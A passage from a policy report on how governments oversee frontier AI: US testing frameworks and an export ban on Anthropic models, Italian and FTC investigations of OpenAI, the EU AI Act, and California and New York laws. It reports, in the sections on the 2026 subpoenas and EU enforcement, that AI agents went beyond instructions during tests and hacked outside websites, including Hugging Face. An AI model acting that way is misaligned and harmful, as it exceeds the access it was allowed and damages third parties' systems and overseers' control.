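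Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official who had overseen export controls, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". His criticism was fair, because Anthropic faced a severe consequence without a published standard to check its model against beforehand. The case for the ban is that officials who thought a dangerous capability might already be in circulation had to act before they could be sure, and they reversed the decision within three weeks.

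CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its results could have helped the public judge whether the ban was justified. But the public learned of its verdict from Anthropic, the company it was examining. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", without giving any figures from their tests.

### The confidential framework of August 2026

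The June executive order also told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Its director uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

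The framework sets 30 days as a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still comply. According to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, the draft order had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. A month is plenty of time for automated hacking tests but far too short for a laboratory trial of biological risk like the one Anthropic supported.

The White House finalised the framework in August, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It did not publish the text. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) described many details as confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they still were. In November the administration declined to give key documents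 to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published ones, and attackers might learn from them. Neither reason applies to the rules on who takes part, how long testers get and what a company should do about a bad result.

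The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected instead that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, check the assessments. This would take time and money, but it wouldn't require making the tests public.

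CAISI became less open. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). That request raised doubts about CAISI's independence from politicians, and it already depended on companies for access.

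| | UK institute | US centre | August 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Company consent | Agreements with five companies | Company consent |
| Main concerns | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | National security risks | Hacking |
| Time before release | No fixed period | No fixed period announced | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Who sees the results | Developer, other governments, sometimes the public | Developer and government | Government, and developers "as appropriate" |
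| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

### Whether consent gives testers better access

The institutes and companies argue that cooperation gets testers further than a legal right of access would. A law has to define in advance what a company must hand over, and a reluctant company would supply only that. A company would probably also share less if it expected its testers to fine it. Testers also need help that is hard to require by law, such as engineers who can explain how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. In its June post, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research.

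This is a good argument for keeping cooperation but a weaker one against a legal minimum. Banks still share information informally with examiners who have a right to see their records. The bills in Congress to make access compulsory would still let companies offer more.

Voluntary testing is also least dependable when it matters most, because a company that suspects its model will do badly, or is racing a rival to release, has the most reason to delay or shorten access. Google DeepMind was the most cooperative developer in early 2024, yet a year later the British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

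Testers who need to be invited back may also hesitate to publish a damning report. There is no clear case of a company withdrawing access in retaliation, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect whether testers had toned down a report to keep a company's goodwill. Confidentiality makes detection even harder. The June order makes the government's access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", so testers may be unable to warn the public about a model.

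In the US, developers may now have less choice about giving the government access to their models than the agreements suggest. Every developer has seen the government force a product off the market within hours, and Anthropic made its new promises in the same post that announced the end of the ban. Anthropic also asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers", since a company that opens its models to testers gains little if its competitors can refuse.

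## Investigations by privacy and consumer protection regulators

Government testers see only what a company agrees to show them, but privacy and consumer protection agencies can demand more, under laws that long predate ChatGPT. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used their powers against OpenAI.

### How an agency compels an answer

A privacy or consumer protection regulator can open a case on its own initiative, often in response to news reports. It sends the company questions and requests documents by a deadline. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can be fined just for ignoring the request. In the US, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce its demand. If the regulator concludes that the company broke the law, it can order changes or seek a penalty, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

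Nobody has comparable power over a voluntary promise, so most signatories of the election accord could ignore the Brennan Center's questions about it.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, opened an investigation. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT.

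The bug started the case, but the Garante's objections went much further. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four:

- OpenAI did not properly inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave out false information about people.
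- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

The GDPR lets a company use personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a contract with that person, or its own "legitimate interest", which the company must weigh against the person's rights.

OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine, the first seven due by 30 April. The table compares the conditions with OpenAI's response, as described in the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

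| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published an explanation in its privacy policy and help centre |
| Let people object to this, including non-users | Provided a form for people in Europe |
| Correct false information about people, or delete it if correction is impossible | Took requests by email or form, while still researching correction |
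| Show the explanation before sign-up | Added links to the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users opt out of training on their chats | Provided a form |
| Keep out minors, going by the age they state | Blocked under-13s, but admitted older children who said a parent had consented |
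| Plan real age verification by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an outside company that checks ages |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance | Ran newspaper notices and gave an interview without agreeing them first |

OpenAI reported on the first seven conditions on 28 April, and ChatGPT came back the same day, about four weeks after the ban. Cyprus Mail (2023) quoted the company as saying it had "addressed or clarified" the Garante's concerns. In some cases OpenAI explained its practices rather than changing them. For instance, it chose legitimate interest as its legal basis for using personal data, so it did not have to ask for consent. According to ThePrint, the objection form required people to give detailed personal information and show, with relevant prompts, that OpenAI was processing their data. That would be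 difficult for someone whose data OpenAI had used in training but whose name produced nothing in ChatGPT.

The information campaign went worst. The Garante objected within three days that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, which the Garante judged below its expectations.

### The fine and the court ruling

The full investigation took much longer than the ban. The Garante formally accused OpenAI of violations in January 2024, reached its decision that November and announced a fine of €15 million in December. The fine had three parts:

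- €9 million for the failings on legal basis, transparency and age checks
- €5.68 million for not running the information campaign as ordered
- €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Garante

The total was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023. The maximum for the most serious violations was 4%, or about €38 million.

OpenAI had argued that ChatGPT began as a free research preview and that it never expected it to become a major consumer service. It had started documenting its legal basis in January 2023, once many Europeans were using the product. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it processes people's data, however popular the product becomes. The Garante had the better argument, because otherwise a developer could ignore the law until its product succeeded.

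A court in Rome suspended the Italian decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court also annulled an order to run a new six-month media campaign, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), part of a list of the law firm's successes for clients. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the court found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, and did not find the company innocent.

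Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator in cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator took this role for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante believed it could still rule on violations that had ended in March 2023, and it passed the question of ChatGPT's false statements about people to the Irish regulator. So after three years, no court had decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models.

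If a regulator can lose a case this way, a company under investigation has a reason to open an office in another country. OpenAI told the Garante that it had been setting up its Irish subsidiary before the bug occurred, so it probably wasn't trying to escape the regulator, but another company might open an office for that reason.

### Which changes lasted

OpenAI made nearly all of its changes because of the ban, not the fine. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, and OpenAI could regain them only by meeting the Garante's conditions. When the Garante set the fine nineteen months later, it still counted the explanations and the age gate in OpenAI's favour. People across Europe could use the objection form, but OpenAI introduced Yoti's age checks only in Italy.

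The nine conditions mostly required OpenAI to change notices, forms and sign-up screens, and none required it to retrain a model or remove personal data from one. The condition on false information came closest to requiring changes to the model. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it corrected errors where it could, for example through further training, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. It also said it could not exclude personal information from training in advance, because models needed such information to learn how language works.

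The investigation produced information about GPT-4's training data that OpenAI had withheld when it released the model. In November 2023 the company told the Garante that more than 99% of its initial training data came from public sources and that Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, was the main source for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Garante published these answers in its decision, with some passages removed.

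### The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 demand

On 13 July 2023, eight days before the White House announced its voluntary commitments, the Washington Post published a leaked civil investigative demand from the FTC to OpenAI. Such a demand is a kind of subpoena that the agency uses before deciding whether to sue. These investigations are supposed to be confidential, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, so without the leak the public might not have known what the agency was asking.

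The FTC was relying on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken this law through its privacy and data security practices or by putting consumers at risk of harm. Such harm included damage to people's reputations, which ChatGPT could cause by inventing facts about them.

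The FTC asked OpenAI for records going back to June 2020. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) lists questions about how the company trained its models and assessed their risks. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit was struck by how much of the demand concerned marketing. OpenAI had to hand over its public statements about what its products could do and how accurate they were, everything it had told people about their risks, and any research on how well consumers understood them. The agency could then compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew.

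Sam Altman called the leak "very disappointing" in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal, but said that OpenAI would work with the FTC and that he was confident the company followed the law. In a September letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), a senator complained that the FTC meant to police AI aggressively without explicit authorisation from Congress. But Section 5 makes no exception for particular technologies, and false claims can mislead customers about a chatbot as easily as about any other product.

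More than three years later, the FTC does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a decision to close the case. In July 2025 the Trump administration called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden in its AI Action Plan, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. It is not publicly known whether this ended the OpenAI inquiry.

### How a broken promise can become deception

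Section 5 of the FTC Act can give a voluntary promise legal force. If a company tells customers that it does something and it doesn't, the FTC can pursue the false statement, even if no law requires the conduct itself.

The agency has long used this approach for privacy. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and accepted an order governing its future conduct. When the FTC later accused it of violating the order, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. The FTC generally can't obtain a fine for a first deceptive act under Section 5, so a heavy penalty usually requires a second offence.

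A consumer protection case can force a company to delete its AI models, as well as correct its privacy notice. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, it had to delete the models it had built with those photos. The FTC has never imposed this remedy on anything as valuable as a frontier model.

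An AI developer might advertise that independent experts test every major model before release, then release one that no outsider has tested. The claim is specific, customers could reasonably rely on it, and the FTC could check it by demanding the testing records. The 2026 accord could produce similar cases. A company that falsely told customers it had engaged an independent auditor would be easy to pursue.

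Vaguer promises would be harder to enforce, and even a specific one might not matter to customers. OpenAI could argue that its promise of computing power didn't matter to them, because people don't choose a chatbot by how many chips its safety researchers get. A company can also protect itself by changing its policy openly, as Anthropic did before dropping its promise to pause. Customers who read the new policy can't easily claim that the old one deceived them.

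The theory also gives companies a reason to promise less. Publishing a detailed safety framework is riskier for a developer than publishing nothing, because a regulator can test the framework's statements. The risk is greatest for specific promises, which are also the most useful to outsiders.

Courts have barely tested how consumer protection law applies to AI companies' claims about safety. The closest case began on 14 October 2026, when a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They allege that it misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A ruling for the states would establish that false assurances about safety can be illegal, but would not necessarily cover a promise to the White House about red-teaming. No court appears to have ruled on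 such a promise.

### The 2026 subpoenas

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. According to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the announcement came a day after technology leaders signed the voluntary accord. The FTC had begun the investigation in the summer, so it was not a reaction to the accord.

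On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. It planned to send demands to other AI organisations later. A person familiar with the demands told Curi that they covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The combination of safeguards and marketing suggests that the FTC is again checking whether what companies do matches what they tell customers.

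On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Such questioning could be much tougher than a Senate hearing. FTC lawyers can question a witness under oath for hours with the company's documents in front of them, whereas senators had seven minutes each with Altman.

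OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors on the day the FTC demanded testimony, warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The break-ins may not have harmed consumers in the sense the law requires. The direct victims were the organisations whose systems the models entered, and some of the models were unreleased, so no customer had bought them. The FTC would have an easier case if it found that a company had assured customers its models were under control while knowing of incidents that suggested otherwise.

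### Where these investigations fall short

Both agencies have worked slowly compared with the companies. The Garante examined ChatGPT as it stood in March 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By the time of the fine, OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1. A fair process requires some delay, because a company needs time to see the accusations and answer them. The Garante imposed its emergency ban quickly because it acted before hearing OpenAI's case, which is hard to justify unless the harm is urgent.

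Confidentiality makes companies more willing to give the FTC trade secrets, and it protects a firm's reputation if an investigation finds nothing. But when an investigation ends without a public result, outsiders can't tell whether the agency cleared the company, lacked evidence or lost interest. The investigation behind the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI could have ended in any of these ways.

The agencies still have no standard for how safe a model must be. A company that warned the public that its model was dangerous might comply with the ban on deception, and the FTC would then have to prove unfairness, which is harder.

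Changes in political leadership may matter most in the US. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which is following up on the accord. He could use the FTC's powers to hold companies to their promises, but his dual role also brings the investigation close to the president's dealings with those companies.

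Anthropic had told investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI also received a subpoena and the FTC would not identify the other people it wanted to question. As long as those names stay confidential, neither Anthropic nor the FTC can show whether the agency has singled the company out.

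## Reporting duties and binding law

Privacy and consumer protection agencies had to apply existing laws, written for other things, to AI models. In October 2023, governments also began to write rules specifically for AI models, starting with reporting duties. Many of these rules resemble the promises companies made to the White House in July 2023, with a deadline or a fine added.

### The US executive order of October 2023

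President Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, which a president can do without Congress. To place duties on private companies, he needed a statute, and he used the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes it as a Cold War law for ensuring the nation's defence. Among other things, the act lets the government demand information from industries that matter to defence.

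The text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This was a large general-purpose model that performed well at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies had to tell the department about:

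- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

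The order made parts of the July promises on red-teaming, security and information sharing compulsory. But companies only had to hand over their test results. They did not have to run any particular test or hold back a model that did badly.

Commerce began requiring reports in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through an order the Congressional Research Service identifies as Executive Order 14148.

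The companies' reports from that year are not public. They may have said little about finished models, since few if any models released before the repeal are known to have passed 10²⁶ operations. But companies also had to report planned training, so officials may have learned something about the next models.

### How the EU's law came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. The Commission's *AI Act* page still describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for high-risk uses, such as sifting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. A model like GPT-4 was hard to classify this way because it has no single use.

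After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to place duties on the models as well. By autumn, its negotiators and the member states were moving towards a system with heavier duties for the most powerful models.

France, Germany and Italy then objected. In a joint paper that November, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards and face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lay in how people used a model rather than in the model, and they worried about holding back European developers. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had both lobbied against strict rules.

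This would have given Europe something close to the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained in July. A company would have had to write down its practices, but nobody could have fined it for ignoring them, at least at first.

Parliament did not give way, and negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. The deal placed binding duties on companies that develop the models, with fines for breaches. The three governments won some concessions, including codes of practice that companies can use to show they comply and lighter duties for models with freely available weights.

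### What developers must do in Europe

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses "systemic risk".

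The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and then has four more duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model, and the buildings and machines it runs on

The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that follow the safety chapter write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before releasing it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

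Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the same legal duties another way. The first list, in August 2025, had 26 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Legal duties do not always give the public more information. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Mistral in June 2026. Under the code, however, companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, and the public may get a summary at most.

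### What the compute thresholds measure

Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). About two of the six run the model, and the other four work out how to adjust it. So a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs roughly

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

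This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but 36% of the American one. The example is close to the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Lawmakers favor compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But it is only a rough proxy for risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took, by estimate, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet it competed with leading American models of the time.

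Training methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that rate has held, abilities that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, so models below a fixed threshold can be more dangerous each year. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses while answering, which can greatly improve its results, and it doesn't measure safeguards.

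These are good reasons not to treat the threshold as a measure of danger, but it works better as a first filter for which developers have to test. The EU law uses it roughly this way. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Biden's order also let Commerce revise its threshold. California's law sets a fixed threshold, and the state's technology department can only advise legislators to change it.

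### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until a year after they began. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

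The office is small for the job. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler described supervision before then as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, explained the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor use after release.

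Virkkunen did not name the companies. The office separately asked more than 30 firms about copyright, focusing on those that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then face a fine.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

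Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and these incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but neither company meant to test its models on strangers' computers. The Commission probably has clearer authority to ask how the companies control the models they already sell. If the exemption does cover the break-ins, the law leaves out a stage of development at which some of the most worrying behaviour has appeared.

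Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about the order of events.

The AI Office does not appear to have fined a model developer by early December 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed most of the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Act began as a law about uses of AI, but the Commission is enforcing the Act's duties on general-purpose models before most of the high-risk rules apply.

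### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, followed much of that advice.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law doesn't set any standard for what developers disclose. Each company explains whether and how it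 manages the risk of a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

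| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Large developers publish and follow one |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
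| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks | No protection of its own |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a company's own safety policy can bind it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A year earlier this would have been an argument about the company's good faith. California's attorney general could now take it to court, but does not appear to have brought any case under the law so far.

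The duty binds a company only to what its framework says. A company may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises outside the framework. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so in February 2026 the law did not prevent it from dropping its promise to pause.

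The incident reports have a different weakness. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and hacking a database causes neither. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the bill Newsom had vetoed, called that a mistake.

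The public won't see the reports that companies do have to file. Anyone can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Legislators and the governor can read them, possibly with passages removed. The office also publishes a yearly summary that doesn't identify companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat an incident, but publishing the number of reports from each company would be easy.

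Late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who happens to see a test result would have to rely on general employment law, which protects people who report a crime or a breach of regulations.

### Which promises of 2023 became duties

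| Promise to the White House | US order, 2023–2025 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Report any results | Test models that pose systemic risk | Publish an approach to testing and follow it |
| Sharing information on risks | Continuing reports to Commerce | Incident reports; answers to the AI Office | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks |
| Protecting model weights | Report the measures taken | Adequate security | Publish an approach and follow it |
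| Bounties for finding flaws | No | No | No |
| Marking AI-generated content | No duty on developers | Yes, since August 2026 | No, but a separate state law covers it |
| Public reports on models | No | Summary of training data | Yes, with each new model |
| Research on societal risks | No | No | No |
| AI for major social problems | No | No | No |

New York's law is close to California's on these points. No law took up three of the promises. Two of them, to "prioritize" research and to help fight climate change, would be hard to write as legal duties. The third, to offer bounties, would be easy to require, and half the companies in Wang and colleagues' study showed no evidence of keeping it.

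The rules on marking AI-generated images have changed most. In 2023 companies had no deadline for developing a watermark. In the EU, new systems that generate images, audio, video or text have had to add machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The White House promise did not cover text.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI rules in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists a March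 2026 framework in which the administration advised Congress to adopt a single federal approach.

None of this has repealed SB 53, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Either Congress has to override it or a court has to strike it down. By December 2026 nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act, the draft with the three-year override, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

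SB 53 also offers a way to settle part of the conflict. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out that if the federal government sets up a good enough system for reporting incidents, California can accept reports made under it, so companies would only have to report once. But companies and the Trump administration have mostly sought to get rid of state laws, and there is still no federal duty to replace them.

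### The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic

The administration that objected to state rules also took the most drastic step of any American government against a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone.

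The ban reached people in California because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, without first publishing a rule, which is how it could act within days of the launch.

Officials and reporters gave different reasons for the order. Anthropic pointed to the Amazon researchers' report on Fable's safeguards. Pakistan Today's *US blocks Anthropic AI exports over security fears* (2026) cited fears that foreign military intelligence services could use the models, and noted questions about the order's legal basis. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export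 controls on latest AI models*). These reasons are compatible but call for different remedies, because a company can fix a filter but will find it much harder to know what would satisfy an official who has lost trust in it.

After the government lifted the order, Fable 5 returned for general use, but Mythos 5 went only to selected American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A few days before the order ended, OpenAI had announced that it would temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, at the administration's request. No law required OpenAI to agree, but its main rival had just lost two products overnight, which probably made the request hard to refuse.

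For a few weeks, then, the US had something like the licensing scheme that Altman had proposed in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. It lacked protections against arbitrary treatment, such as a published test, a deadline for a decision and a clear way to appeal. SB 53 has a published procedure, but its penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

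### Cost, rigidity and small firms

Critics of binding rules worry mainly that compliance costs too much, that laws can't keep up with the technology, and that small firms will suffer most.

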